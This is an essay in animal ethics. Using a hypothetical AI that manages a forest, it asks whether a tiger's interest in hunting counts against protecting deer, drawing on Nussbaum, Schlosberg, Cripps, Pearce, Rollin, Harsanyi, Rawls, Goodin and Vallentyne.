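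### Nussbaum's objection to McMahan

Nussbaum, writing in The New York Review of Books, rejects McMahan's suggestion that people might engineer predation out of existence. She says it would surely lead to a chaos of overpopulation and that it doesn't show respect for most predators, which are not to blame for their tendencies. The two hardly disagree about overpopulation, since McMahan would also wait for a better understanding of ecology, and his case against predation doesn't depend on blaming predators.

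Her theory can supply a better, though narrower, reason. Nussbaum told Link and Wilkins that a species is not the sort of thing anyone can treat unjustly, so the disrespect must fall on individual tigers. Her list of capabilities includes reproductive health, which sterilisation would take from every one of them. The last tigers would also have no others of their kind, and she says that a species' survival is typically necessary for its members to flourish. But in her conversation with Bendik-Keymer she was willing to use contraception to limit elk, so she can't think that contraception always wrongs an animal. Her objection works best against sterilising a whole species, because when managers only limit a herd of elk, some elk still have calves and the rest still have company.

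Nussbaum has less to say against redesigning predators, because it need not frustrate any animal. A tiger cub born without the wish to hunt may flourish if we judge it by its own form of life, but it looks more like an animal with a disability if we judge it by the life of earlier tigers. She tells us to use the norm of the species, but that rule doesn't settle which norm to use when someone has deliberately changed the species.

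### Mandle's objection

In *Nussbaum on the Animals*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Jon Mandle (2006) asks how we could tell whether the ball on a rope is "a worthy substitute or an insult to its dignity". Suppose that keeping a tiger from hunting is bad because frustration is painful, and that the tiger's apparent satisfaction shows the ball has relieved that pain. A utilitarian, who cares only about how the tiger feels, would reach the same conclusion without appealing to dignity. But if dignity matters apart from pain, the tiger's satisfaction can't show that the ball is a worthy substitute, because a contented animal may still be leading an undignified life. Mandle says he means to raise questions, not to refute Nussbaum.

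The review *Can Applied Ethics Lead to Justice for Animals* quotes a passage from the 2023 book in which Nussbaum still attributes to each individual creature a dignity that law and politics must respect. Yet the evidence she says would change her mind about cats is evidence of depression and misery, which a utilitarian would also accept.

Nussbaum's best reply is that a treatment can violate an animal's dignity even if it leaves the animal satisfied. Suppose the AI could put a drug in the tiger's meat that removed the urge to hunt and left it drowsy and content. If only frustration mattered, the drug would be as good as giving the tiger a ball. Nussbaum can say that the drug is much worse. In *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights* (2023), an interview with Jack McCordick, she complained that utilitarians focus on "a passive state of satisfaction", whereas living beings want to be active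 architects of their own lives. A tiger playing with a ball still uses its strength, but the drug takes away the use of its powers, as painless declawing does to a cat.

According to this reply, the tiger's satisfaction is good but insufficient evidence that a substitute works. Nussbaum has another reason to be wary of that evidence. In her lecture she cites the psychologist Martin Seligman, whose experiments left dogs so helpless that they had immense difficulty learning to move of their own accord. A tiger that lies quietly beside its ball may be content, or it may have given up. It would be more reassuring if the tiger kept going back to the ball when it had other things to do.

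Dignity may also help to tell a good substitute from an insulting one. According to notes on the earlier part of her chapter, also called *Frontiers of Justice Ch 6*, a dignified existence includes the freedom to act in ways characteristic of the species rather than perform silly and degrading stunts. A tiger that ambushes a lure is acting for itself, not performing for an audience as it would by jumping through a hoop. By this test the Bronx ball isn't insulting, but it is a rather poor substitute because it gives the tiger nothing to stalk or chase. A lure that hid, dodged and led to a meal would be better. Dignity can therefore affect which substitute the AI should provide, since a utilitarian would pay for the better lure only if the tiger felt better for it, whereas Nussbaum could ask for it even if the tiger seemed equally happy with either.

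But once Nussbaum says that unused powers matter even when the tiger doesn't miss them, a critic can reply that killing is one of those powers. Cripps reports that David Schlosberg thinks the ball sanitises the tiger's life to spare human discomfort. Nussbaum can't answer him by saying the tiger is content, so she has to rely on her judgment that a capability to kill has no ethical value. Mandle questions that judgment too. He understands that the capability has no value for the small animals, but asks whether that is reason enough for her conclusion. It may be reason enough to deny that the tiger is entitled to the deer. Nussbaum thinks people should have the chance to flourish in their own way provided they do no harm to others, and she could apply the same limit to tigers. But this doesn't show that a tiger loses nothing by not killing.

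### Who chooses the description?

We can describe almost any capability so generally that a substitute will satisfy it. A pig roots in the soil, but a farmer might call this a capability to explore and give the pig a rubber toy. Nussbaum told McCordick about a 2016 court ruling against a US Navy sonar programme that had delayed whales' migration and reproduction without causing them physical pain. She approves of the ruling, but the Navy could have said that the whales still had the capability to migrate and breed, only a little later. OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, a review of her book, raises this difficulty. Her approach appealed partly because it condemned interference with an animal's characteristic way of life. If people may change that way of life, it becomes harder to say which interference is unacceptable.

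Others doubt that her choices rest on any principle. In a comment under Mandle's post, Will Wilkinson called them "maddeningly arbitrary". He wrote that predators like to rip the heads off small animals and that Nussbaum's theory merely projects her distaste. Coffey says more gently that Nussbaum wants a framework to rationalise intuitions she already has, and that readers with different intuitions may therefore not be convinced.

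Nussbaum's remarks on predators suggest a principle, although she doesn't state it in this form. We should describe an animal's drive more generally only when the animal can't act on the specific description without harming another sentient animal, and only as generally as we must to remove the victim. The pig and the whale have no victims, so the farmer and the Navy have no excuse for redescribing what these animals do. The tiger does have victims, so the AI may take away the deer, but it should preserve as much as it can of the stalking, the chase and the struggle. Disgust isn't the test. In The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum allows predators to kill insects, however messily, because she believes that insects aren't sentient.

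We can use this principle to decide when to look for a more general description of an animal's drive, but not whether that description is true. A tiger's drive might be broad enough for a good lure to satisfy, or so narrow that only living prey will. If it is narrow, a tiger given only a lure will still be frustrated, even if we call its drive a need to exercise predatory capacities. Nussbaum therefore has to revise her description if evidence about tigers contradicts it, even though accepting the description would help protect deer.

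Nussbaum told McCordick that each kind of animal should have its own list of capabilities, and that we should rely on people who have lived with baboons or elephants for years to tell us what matters to an animal. But accurate reports from experts on tigers and deer could still leave open whether a tiger should have the deer. Nussbaum also asks what animals would choose if they could speak. Coffey objects in The New Atlantis that this credits them with a kind of deliberation foreign to the way most animals live. Even if they could deliberate this way, the tiger might choose the deer, and the deer would surely want the tiger to have the lure. Someone has to decide between them, and an AI's designers may largely make that decision when they describe the tiger's interest. If they describe it as an interest in using the tiger's powers, the AI will look for a better lure, but if they describe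 it as an interest in killing deer, the AI will find a conflict that no lure can resolve.

### If the substitute fails

Suppose the evidence showed that tigers remained miserable even with the best lures. The deer would have a claim to life and bodily integrity, and the tiger would have a claim to an outlet for its drive. Nussbaum doesn't let a large gain for one cancel a loss for the other. Her reply to Link discusses such dilemmas in general. She says we should ask the "tragic question" of whether both options involve doing wrong. If they do, we should do as little harm as we can and acknowledge our guilt towards the losing side. Then, following the philosopher Hegel, we should try to bring about a world in which nobody faces the same choice.

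The AI would probably have to stop the hunt, since frustrating one tiger is a smaller harm than the deaths of all the deer it would kill. Nussbaum hoped to avoid this weighing, and she ends up close to McMahan. But she would add that the AI had wronged the tiger and still owed it a better substitute. Cripps doubts that a theory of justice can handle so many conflicts between individual animals, and considers the problem intractable for Nussbaum's version. An AI that can feed every predator without a victim would remove many of these conflicts, but not those caused by the drive to hunt.

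A lure is more likely to work partly than to fail completely. Nussbaum asks only for an adequate life, so if the tiger is sometimes restless but above the threshold, the remaining harm gives it no claim of justice, although a kind AI might still try to reduce it. If the tiger is below the threshold, the AI does it an injustice, however many deer benefit. Nussbaum doesn't say where the threshold for predatory activity lies, and two people who agreed about everything the tiger did and felt could still disagree about whether it had reached it.

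## The view that hunting is part of a predator's good

Suppose the AI builds a lure that the tiger chases every evening without any sign of frustration. McMahan would see little left to worry about. Nussbaum could accept the arrangement too, since the capability she describes doesn't require a victim. Other writers think the tiger has still lost something, because hunting is part of a good life for a tiger whether or not the tiger would miss it.

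### What a contented tiger might lack

The case for this view is easiest to see with people. Suppose a surgeon's hands begin to shake, and her colleagues secretly replace her patients with lifelike dummies. She goes on operating until she retires, as happy as ever, but most of us would say her life has got worse because she wrongly thinks she is curing people. A tiger's stalking also has an aim, which is to catch an animal, and a lure gives the tiger the experience of success without the animal.

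But the surgeon cares about her patients' recovery, whereas we have no reason to think that a tiger cares about anything beyond catching something that runs and eating it. If the lure really hides, escapes from a clumsy tiger and gives meat to a skilful one, it doesn't deceive the tiger about much.

A stronger version of the argument concerns independence. A wild tiger keeps itself alive by its own skill. It learns where deer drink and which paths they take, and enough of its attacks succeed to feed it, though most fail. If the AI feeds the tiger no matter how badly it hunts, the tiger's survival no longer depends on this skill, and the chase becomes a game. The AI could restore some independence by letting the tiger go hungry for a day or two when it misses the lure. The more of the hunt the AI restores, the less the tiger has lost. If only the deer's death is missing, anyone who still thinks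 the tiger is worse off must believe that killing is itself good for it.

### Schlosberg on tigers and gazelles

The political theorist David Schlosberg comes close to believing that hunting is part of a predator's good. He complained that the ball sanitises the tiger's life, and he thinks this keeps people from understanding what a good life for that species involves. Cripps quotes his remark, from a 2007 book on environmental justice, that tigers "only play with balls when deprived of that capability", meaning the capability to hunt and eat other animals.

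Cripps connects this complaint with the row over Knut, a polar bear cub that Berlin Zoo raised by hand after his mother rejected him. An animal rights activist argued that Knut would become dependent on people and unable to function as a bear, and within a year a zoologist called him a psychopath. Cripps takes this as a reason to be wary of programmes that mimic a predator's hunting. But Knut grew up among people and without his mother, whereas the AI's tiger grew up wild. And if hand-rearing did disturb Knut, he presumably felt it, so his case isn't evidence that a contented predator is missing anything.

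Schlosberg also thinks that Nussbaum misunderstands gazelles. He would extend justice beyond individual animals to species and ecosystems, and he says that for some creatures being food is "the essence of functioning". Just as an acorn can become an oak or feed a squirrel, a gazelle can breed or feed a tiger, and he counts either outcome as a form of flourishing, as long as we remember that creatures flourish in relation to one another. If he were right, the AI would have little conflict to resolve, because being eaten would be one way for prey to flourish.

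Cripps answers that predation may plausibly benefit gazelles as a species, by limiting their numbers and weeding out the least fit, but it does not benefit the gazelle in the tiger's jaws. Similarly, the labour of slaves may have held Roman society together without making the slaves' lives better. Cripps also imagines ten people in a lifeboat that can hold only nine. Each of them has an interest in somebody going overboard, but not in being that person.

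Nussbaum makes a similar reply in The New York Review of Books, saying that antelopes "were not made to be food". Being eaten is not among the goals of an antelope's life, and antelopes would not have survived as a species if they weren't fairly good at escaping. She says that calling it an antelope's destiny to be torn apart is like calling it a woman's destiny to be raped. The comparison is harsh but fair, since something can happen regularly to members of a group without being part of their good. But if we judge an animal's good by what it strives for, hunting seems to be part of a tiger's good, because tigers plainly strive to catch deer. Nussbaum's reply refutes the idea that the deer loses nothing, but it doesn't weaken the tiger's claim.

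According to Cripps, Schlosberg accepted in a 2009 conference paper that stable ecosystems come at the expense of individual animals, and that capabilities can therefore conflict. He still wants justice for ecosystems and thinks we can find ways to handle the conflicts. Cripps also cites Anders Schinkel, who objects that Nussbaum's proposal would mean "the end of the natural world as we know it". That may be true even if the AI keeps the food web stable, because machines would be doing what predators used to do. But Schinkel's objection is about what happens to the forest, and someone could make it even if every tiger and deer were better off.

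### Risk and the powers of prey

A more careful version of Schlosberg's idea is that prey benefit from the risk of being eaten, though not from being eaten. James Hatley has written of the "uncanny goodness" of our own vulnerability to predators in wild places. Simon Hailwood's *Bewildering Nussbaum* (2012) used this idea against Nussbaum. As Cripps reports the argument, Nussbaum bases the kinship between humans and other animals on the fact that both have animal bodies, and to have such a body is to be edible. She therefore seems to want to remove part of what the kinship is based on. This isn't much of a problem for the AI, since a deer it protects still has an edible body.

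Cripps's better example is the pronghorn, a very fast North American mammal that resembles an antelope. Its speed probably evolved under pressure from the American cheetah, which is now extinct. In 2006 a group of scientists proposed bringing in cheetahs from the Old World, partly because the pronghorn now looks "overbuilt" for the life it leads. Perhaps a pronghorn can't flourish fully unless something gives it a reason to run. Cripps compares it to high-altitude mountaineers, for whom a good life includes serious danger. But the fall from a rock face that killed the climber John Bachar was not part of his good, though the risk of falling may have been.

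Cripps raises several doubts about this argument. Bachar chose to climb, but no pronghorn chooses to live among cheetahs, and the danger to prey is high and constant. Under Nussbaum's theory, it is unjust if people have to take high risks with some capabilities to secure others. The scientists may also have meant only that the species suffers from its unused speed, and predation may not be the only thing that would make a pronghorn run.

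Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka make a similar argument in *Zoopolis* (2011), which treats wild animals as sovereign communities. Rescuing one child from danger helps that child, but abolishing every risk would leave people little freedom to develop their abilities. They think it can likewise be right to rescue a single animal in distress but wrong to try to end predation. This is a stronger objection to an AI that protects every deer than to one that rescues a single deer. But the comparison with children makes predation seem less harmful than it is, because no parent would accept a policy under which a large share of children were eaten, even if it made the survivors more capable.

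Conservationists have tried to teach prey to escape predators without using a real one. By 1986 only 18 black-footed ferrets were left, and captive-bred young released in Wyoming were too relaxed about eagles, coyotes and badgers. Susan McCarthy describes in *Becoming a Tiger* (2004) how researchers put a stuffed badger on wheels, chased the ferrets into burrows with it, and fired rubber bands at them to make the badger more frightening. The training was only partly successful, and the ferrets eventually started riding on the badger's back. A machine that could keep a deer alert would need to be more convincing, and it would bring back some of the fear that the AI is trying to prevent.

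Before their release, the ferrets also spend thirty days living in real burrows and killing prairie dogs. Ferrets with this training survive about ten times as well as those released straight from a cage. Hunting skill is valuable to a ferret that must feed itself, but we can't infer from this how valuable it is to a predator with another source of food.

### Hunting that animals teach and share

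For some predators, hunting is also a large part of social life. *Justice, Environment and Virtue in Martha Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach* (Newbrook 2017) discusses Daniel Crescenzo's argument about wolves. A pack on a hunt uses its keen senses, feels excitement, cooperates, and forms a goal and carries it out, which in Nussbaum's terms exercises senses, emotions, affiliation and practical reason all at once. Crescenzo thinks that for at least some predators, the ability to kill can't easily be separated from these other capabilities. A wolf given a ball on a rope instead of prey might lose much of its social and mental life.

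Orcas show how much animals can learn about hunting from one another. In the north-eastern Pacific, some orcas eat fish and others hunt seals and other sea mammals. The two groups share waters but keep apart. On the beaches of the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, orcas slide ashore to seize young elephant seals. A calf takes years to master this dangerous manoeuvre, and adults sometimes push it up the beach and help it back into the water. If an AI protected the seals, the orcas would lose a source of meat and a skill that older animals pass on to the young.

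This is the best evidence that hunting can be good for a predator in ways that its appetite doesn't explain. It applies less to our tiger, which hunts alone, although a tigress spends many months with her cubs while they learn to hunt. But it doesn't show that cooperation or teaching requires a victim. *Nature without Suffering* proposes robot prey that would run about in the wild and release cultured meat when a predator caught them. Wolves could pursue one as a pack, and a mother could teach her young to catch it, provided its behaviour was as varied and challenging as an elk's. People still practise archery and fencing, although they no longer need them for fighting. Orcas might be harder to satisfy, because a group's hunting tradition suits a particular animal on a particular coast. A robot that called for different tactics would end that tradition even if it kept the orcas busy.

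Diets that orcas learn from one another can also change, though the change can harm the orcas. In 1970, three mammal-eating orcas held captive in a bay in British Columbia refused fish for more than ten weeks. One died before the other two began to eat fish. An AI trying to change what orcas hunt would do better to start with calves than with adults.

A shared tradition may increase the predator's loss without giving it a right to the prey. Cripps mentions customs that people defend as culturally important, including bullfighting and Icelandic whaling. We can believe that bullfighting holds a community together and still think the bull's suffering is too great to justify it. The same reasoning applies to wolves, although they can't reconsider their customs as people can. Newbrook notes that Crescenzo did not mean his argument to excuse us from protecting prey. A wolf stopped from hunting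 loses only some of its capabilities, while an elk that is eaten alive loses all of them.

### Why typical behaviour need not be good

Schlosberg infers what is good for tigers from what tigers do, and that inference needs defending. When a male lion takes over a pride, he usually kills the cubs of the male he has driven out. The philosopher David Pearce (2009) says in BLTC's *Reprogramming Predators* that about a third of lion cubs die this way. The behaviour is natural and typical, and it helps the male father his own cubs. But if somebody kept him from the cubs and he didn't mind, we would hardly think he was missing part of a good life.

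Some philosophers judge a living thing by how its species lives. Philippa Foot held in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that there is something wrong with a wolf that shares the pack's meat but takes no part in the hunt. That seems right if the question is whether it is a good specimen of a wolf. But the wolf may not be worse off, since it eats just as well and is less likely to be injured. Anyone who thinks hunting is part of a wolf's good has to explain why being a better specimen is better for the wolf.

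The best explanation is that hunting, unlike killing cubs, fills much of a predator's waking life and uses nearly all its abilities. A tiger that never stalked or chased anything would have little use for its patience, hearing or strength. This is a good reason to think that hunting is part of the tiger's good, even if a tiger that never hunted wouldn't mind. But it's a reason to value the long effort before the kill more than the kill itself, and a good lure can preserve most of that effort.

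The deer has a nature too, so the same principle applies to both animals, as with Salt's right to a natural life, and the deer has more to lose. Even if hunting is part of the tiger's good, then, it doesn't follow that the AI should permit the hunt. But the residual harm would be greater, so the AI would have a reason to improve the lure even for a tiger that seemed perfectly happy.

### Protecting animals only from people

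Cripps sketches a theory that would give the tiger more than this. On this theory, justice for wild animals may require only that human beings, acting together, don't undermine their central capabilities. People would then wrong a gazelle by destroying its habitat but not by failing to save it from a tiger. An AI that humans built to stop tigers from hunting might be an injustice, because the people behind it would be undermining one of the tigers' capabilities, whereas a tiger that kills a deer isn't part of any human institution.

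Cripps acknowledges the difficulty with this theory. If a hurricane flattens a village, the villagers are entitled to help from the state, and it is hard to say why chimpanzees that lose their forest in the same storm are entitled to nothing. Many people think we owe a quick and painless death to a deer hit by a car, and a deer that a predator has maimed and abandoned suffers just as much. Cripps therefore offers the theory only as a suggestion. The theory also depends on people being able to leave nature alone, and Cripps admits that, as the climate warms, it may soon be impossible to say which animals we have left alone.

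### Pearce's proposal to reprogram predators

The AI could reprogram tigers so that it would not have to frustrate them for ever. Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering throughout the living world, suggests reprogramming as an alternative to letting carnivores die out through contraception, which he and McMahan both consider. He points to experiments in which researchers steered a rat through electrodes in the pleasure centres of its brain, and suggests fitting predators with similar implants, along with cameras and satellite tracking. He also hopes that genetic changes could extend a lioness's nurturing behaviour to other species. Between 2002 and 2004 a Kenyan lioness called Kamunyak adopted at least six baby oryxes, one after another, and guarded them from leopards and other lions. An official thought she must be mentally disturbed. Her case shows that a lion can treat a calf as something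 other than food, but not that a whole population could live this way.

The implants would work on living animals. Pearce does not consider them inhumane, because they would cause no pain and the animal would never feel coerced. But a tiger with an implant would be much like a tiger with a drug in its meat, so anyone who objects to the drug because it replaces the tiger's own activity should also object to the implant.

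*Nature without Suffering*, which Pearce wrote with Stijn Bruers and others, avoids this problem by proposing only redesign, with each generation a little better adapted to eating plants than the last. The giant panda, whose ancestors ate meat, evolved in a similar way. The essay treats robot prey as a stopgap, because somebody would have to maintain the robots for ever and predation would resume if civilisation collapsed. It argues for redesign over extinction partly because redesign would be easier to undo if it proved to be a mistake.

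A common objection is that a lion that doesn't hunt is no longer a real lion. Pearce replies that if an animal's nature causes terrible suffering, calling it natural is no reason to preserve it. He argues that we would offer a killer a cure for violent psychopathy even though it might take away his former identity. *Nature without Suffering* adds that redesign would leave every existing predator as it is, and that human activity has already determined which predators are alive today. This last point is weak, because people have influenced which tigers exist mostly by accident, and that influence doesn't settle whether anyone may decide what tigers will want.

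People who dislike the idea of peaceable tigers may object for any of three reasons. They may believe that redesigning tigers harms the altered animals. They may think it disrespects tigers as a kind, even if every altered tiger thrives. Or they may feel that the world would be poorer without animals that hunt.

### Whether redesign harms the cub

Suppose the AI arranges for a tigress to mate with a particular male so that her cubs will lack the drive to hunt. Bramble's point about modified predators applies to these cubs. Without the AI's plan they would never have existed, so they can't complain that they would have been better off as hunters. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a cub's life is worth living, it is hard to say that the plan made the cub worse off.

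The problem doesn't arise with every method. If the AI edits a gene in an embryo that already exists, the same cub would probably have lived anyway and grown up to hunt, so we can ask which life would have been better for it. The altered cub misses out on hunting but also avoids the hunger and injuries that come with it. Once altered tigers breed, however, they will mate at different times than they would have without the edit and so have different cubs, and before long every tiger will owe its existence to the programme.

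*Nature without Suffering* mentions the non-identity problem but sets it aside, arguing that plant-eaters need not have worse lives than predators. This will satisfy anyone who measures a life by how it feels, but someone who thinks hunting is good for a tiger whatever the tiger feels will believe the altered cub's life lacks something even when its welfare is high.

That belief depends on judging the cub by the life of ordinary tigers, a choice that Nussbaum's species norm left open. In a doctoral thesis, Crescenzo (2016) develops a version of the capabilities approach in which an individual has value because of its form of life, not the capacities it actually has. A tiger born blind still has a tiger's form of life, which is why we think its blindness is a misfortune. We could also think it a misfortune for a tiger to be born without the urge to hunt. But if its parents and all its neighbours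 lack the urge too, and its body is suited to eating plants, it seems to have a new form of life, as pandas do, and we don't think it a misfortune for pandas that they don't hunt. The complaint is therefore strongest for the first generations, which would still have bodies suited to hunting but no urge to hunt. Crescenzo also holds that we owe more to animals that we have made vulnerable, so whoever redesigned the tigers would have to look after any that couldn't digest their food or defend themselves.

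### Rollin and the blind hens

The non-identity problem can seem to excuse too much. Breeders have given some dogs faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe. A particular bulldog would not have existed without this breeding, and its life may well be worth living, but the breeders still seem to have done something wrong. The philosopher Bernard Rollin proposed in *The Frankenstein Syndrome* (1995) that animals people engineer should be no worse off than the parent stock would have been without the engineering. This rule explains the wrong because it compares the new animals with their parent stock, whether or not the new animals would otherwise have existed. Under this rule, breeding the bulldog was wrong, but redesigning tigers is permissible if peaceable tigers fare as well as hunting ones.

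Rollin used Aristotle's word *telos* for the needs and interests that make a pig a pig, and he argued that farmers wrong animals by frustrating those needs and interests. He thought this was a reason to respect the interests an animal has, but not a reason against creating animals with different interests. A hen in a cage suffers because she wants to nest and can't. Rollin would rather have given her somewhere to nest, but if the industry refused, he saw nothing wrong in principle with producing hens that had no urge to nest.

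Many people find this repellent, and a strain of chickens that is blind from birth has become the standard test of the idea. The blindness began as an accident of breeding, and the blind birds seem to mind crowding less than sighted ones do. Paul Thompson discussed them in "The Opposite of Human Enhancement" (2008). If welfare is all that matters and the crowded barns will stay, farmers apparently ought to switch to blind hens. Most people are sure this would be wrong, but Thompson found it surprisingly difficult to say why. These hens never had any sight to lose, and each of them may suffer less than a sighted hen would in her place.

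Part of the explanation is surely that the farmers caused the problem and would be altering the hens to avoid the expense of giving them more room. The AI would be altering tigers to protect deer, and no amount of room would stop a hunting tiger from killing its prey. *Nature without Suffering* relies on a similar distinction when it rejects engineering prey that don't mind being attacked, which it compares to altering people so that they don't mind being slaves. Redesigning tigers would prevent the attacks instead of making the victims accept them.

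Blindness is also a loss in almost any surroundings. A blind hen would be worse off than a sighted one in a farmyard, but a peaceable tiger might do well in any forest with enough for it to eat. The objection that blind hens can do less is weaker when applied to the tigers, at least if the AI removes only their urge to kill and they can still see, run, swim and play. A sluggish animal that did nothing but chew leaves would be more like the blind hens.

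### Disrespect for tigers as a kind

Despite these differences, redesigning tigers to suit a plan may still seem arrogant. Nussbaum can't say that the plan treats the species unjustly, because she thinks only individuals can suffer injustice. Schlosberg can, because he includes species among the subjects of justice. But a species has no point of view from which anything could go badly, and tigers have always been changing. It is hard to see what the species itself would lose if its members changed again and continued to thrive.

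The complaint makes more sense if it is about the character of whoever does the redesigning. Newbrook argues that trying to bring all wild animals under human justice shows a lack of humility, because people have no right to assume such authority over other species. Newbrook draws partly on Eric Katz, who holds that a natural thing becomes an artefact when human purposes govern it. Katz thinks a forest that people manage throughout is worth less than a wild one, even if nobody could tell them apart.

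Newbrook admits that Katz's argument won't persuade someone who already wants to protect prey. That person can agree that an animal's independence is valuable and still think that a longer and safer life makes up for losing some of it. The appeal to humility is harder to dismiss, because people who try to improve nature have often been wrong about what would improve it. That is a good reason to proceed slowly and to prefer reversible changes. But an AI that can feed the tiger and keep the forest stable already has the power to decide whether the deer lives, and it uses that power even if it leaves the deer to die. If it could save the deer with little harm to the tiger, it would be wrong to let the deer die just to avoid seeming arrogant.

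### What the world would lose

Someone might accept all this and still regret the thought of a world in which nothing hunts. McMahan grants that a species can have a value that isn't value for anybody, and perhaps hunting has it too. Newbrook discusses the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who thinks people who regard predation as an evil can't properly value nature, because predation helped make nature what it is. Jennifer Everett and Raterman reply that we can value what predation produced without valuing all the pain that went into it, so we can admire a tiger's speed and stealth while wishing no deer had died to produce them.

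Tigers that no longer hunted might keep much of what we admire in them for a long time, just as the pronghorn is still very fast thousands of years after the last American cheetah died. But the hunt itself would end at once, and some people think it is the most impressive thing a tiger does. *Nature without Suffering* asks us to imagine aliens who live on a planet without predators and genetically engineer some. We would be horrified, which suggests that hunting isn't valuable enough to justify introducing it. It might still be valuable enough for us to regret losing it, since people often care more about keeping what they have than about acquiring something equally good.

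Pearce adds that an ecosystem has limited room, so keeping lions means going without the plant-eaters that could live in their place. *Nature without Suffering* also argues that a value somebody feels should come before one that nobody feels. In a museum fire, for example, we should save a baby rather than the Mona Lisa, because only the baby cares what happens to it. This comparison counts against letting deer die for the sake of the spectacle, but not against the tiger's own interest in hunting, because the tiger has a point of view and may care a great deal about the hunt.

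## The view that an interest in killing others gives no claim at all

The views discussed so far all give the tiger's loss some weight, even when the deer's loss counts for more. Some theorists would exclude the tiger's loss from the weighing altogether. Suppose a man likes to spy on his neighbour, and he loses that pleasure when she buys curtains. Most of us would say his disappointment is no reason at all against the curtains, rather than a small reason that her privacy outweighs. If the tiger's interest in hunting is like that, the AI has nothing to weigh against the deer's life, however much the tiger enjoys the hunt.

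The best-known versions of this idea come from John Harsanyi, John Rawls and Robert Goodin. All three were writing about people, so their reasons may not apply to a tiger.

### Harsanyi on malice

Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, judged how well a person's life goes by that person's own preferences, corrected for factual mistakes, careless reasoning and strong passing emotions. He called these corrected preferences the person's true preferences. In 1977 he argued that utilitarians must exclude even true preferences if they spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

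He argued that our duties to one another come from general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt somebody else out of spite. Even a huge crowd of sadists who would all enjoy one victim's pain gives us no reason to inflict it. A sadist remains a member of the moral community and his other interests still count, but the hostile part of his personality does not.

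The tiger has no hostile part to exclude, because malice involves wanting someone else to suffer and a tiger presumably doesn't care whether the deer suffers. We have no reason to think the tiger would feel cheated if the deer died painlessly at the first touch. Even if we sympathise more with the deer, we can sympathise with a tiger that wants to catch something in a way we can't with a torturer.

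Harsanyi's second exclusion, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, is of "spurious" preferences, such as those of a neurotic who keeps washing his hands under an inner compulsion. The neurotic's washing goes against what he really wants. As far as we know, a well-fed tiger that goes on stalking deer has no wish to be rid of its drive, so its hunting does not seem compulsive in this sense. It is more like hunger and curiosity, which Harsanyi describes as basic instinctive drives. We often eat simply because we are hungry, without thinking about the pleasure of eating, and he regards this as a genuine desire. A tiger's desire to hunt could count in the same way, even if the tiger got no pleasure from hunting.

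Harsanyi saw his exclusion of malice as one case of the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's wider principle that we need to respect only legitimate interests. Nelson never gave a clear test of which interests are legitimate, and Harsanyi thought a satisfactory one would be a major step forward.

### Rawls on interests that require injustice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would occupy or what they would want from life. He thinks they would choose equal liberty and so agree not to press claims that violate it. A man who later finds that he enjoys seeing others less free therefore has no claim to this enjoyment. A utilitarian has to weigh the man's pleasure against the harm it does, but Rawls gives it no weight, because "interests requiring the violation of justice have no value".

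This rule excludes more interests than Harsanyi's because motive is irrelevant. A slaveholder might bear his slaves no ill will and only want cheap cotton, but his interest in owning them would still count for nothing. The tiger's interest in hunting is also excluded, even though the tiger feels no malice.

Another difference between the tiger and the slaveholder is that the tiger can't revise its aims to suit a principle. Rawls expects people to take the principles of justice into account when they plan their lives and decide what to hope for, and a slaveholder could have found happiness in something other than subjecting people. Ignoring the tiger's interest in hunting would therefore be harsher than ignoring the slaveholder's interest in keeping slaves.

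The rule also applies only if the deer's death would be an injustice, and that may depend on how much harm preventing it would do. We think a child is entitled to protection from a dangerous dog, partly because a muzzle does the dog little harm. If the deer's claim to protection likewise depends on what protection does to the tiger, we have to consider the tiger's interest before we can conclude that it counts for nothing.

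Rawls avoids this circle because his imaginary people settle the principles before they know their particular interests. Applying his method to tigers and deer would mean imagining choosers who don't know which they will be. They would probably insist on protection for deer, since a tiger kills many deer and each chooser is far more likely to be a deer. But they would also care how they would live as tigers, and would ask for good substitutes for hunting. Once they had agreed, no tiger could demand a deer, but the choosers would have taken the interest in hunting into account when they chose the principles.

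### Goodin on laundering preferences

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, begins by arguing that theories that count only the satisfaction of wants can't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging a sadist. The usual remedy is to give the potential victim rights. Goodin calls this an output filter, because it counts every preference and then forbids certain results. An input filter excludes some preferences from the start. He prefers input filters, partly because a government that counts its citizens' wish to humiliate someone has already shown that person disrespect, even if a right then stops the government from acting on that wish.

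Goodin looks for reasons for excluding a preference that the person with the preference could himself accept. If an addict wishes he didn't crave a drug, we respect his own wishes by ignoring the craving. Two neighbours may each agree to stop meddling in the other's life if the other does the same. Goodin even finds such a reason for the sadist, who enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on public policies that respect his victims.

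None of these reasons applies to the tiger. It presumably doesn't wish it had different desires. It can't make a bargain with the deer, which have nothing to give up in return, and its enjoyment doesn't depend on anybody's respect for deer. Goodin also appeals to Harsanyi's point that sympathy can't oblige us to serve desires that conflict with it, but Harsanyi meant this to apply to sadists.

The worry about disrespect is also weaker for deer, because they can't feel humiliated, as a woman may well feel when she learns that officials took her neighbours' contempt for her into account. An output filter that forbids the AI to let tigers kill deer would protect the deer just as well. Goodin points out that people's objectionable preferences can still affect the choice among the options that an output filter leaves. He considers this a drawback, but it would benefit the tiger. The AI could rule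 out the hunt and still consider the tiger's desire to hunt when choosing between a ball and a fast, evasive lure.

### Vallentyne's middle position

Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, seeks a position between counting suspect pleasures in full and ignoring them. He imagines that Robert can play either disco or opera for Maria. Robert likes both equally, but Maria doesn't like opera, and Robert enjoys making her listen to music she doesn't like. Disco gives each of them 60 units of welfare. Opera gives Robert 120 and Maria nothing. The totals are equal, so a utilitarian who counts every pleasure has no reason to prefer disco. Vallentyne thinks this is wrong, because Maria would lose out merely because Robert has a nasty taste.

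In a second version, Maria also has a meddlesome desire. She wants Robert to listen to opera. Opera now gives her 70 units and still gives Robert 120. If we left out both suspect pleasures, disco would win by 120 to 60. But both are better off with opera, and Vallentyne thinks we should choose it.

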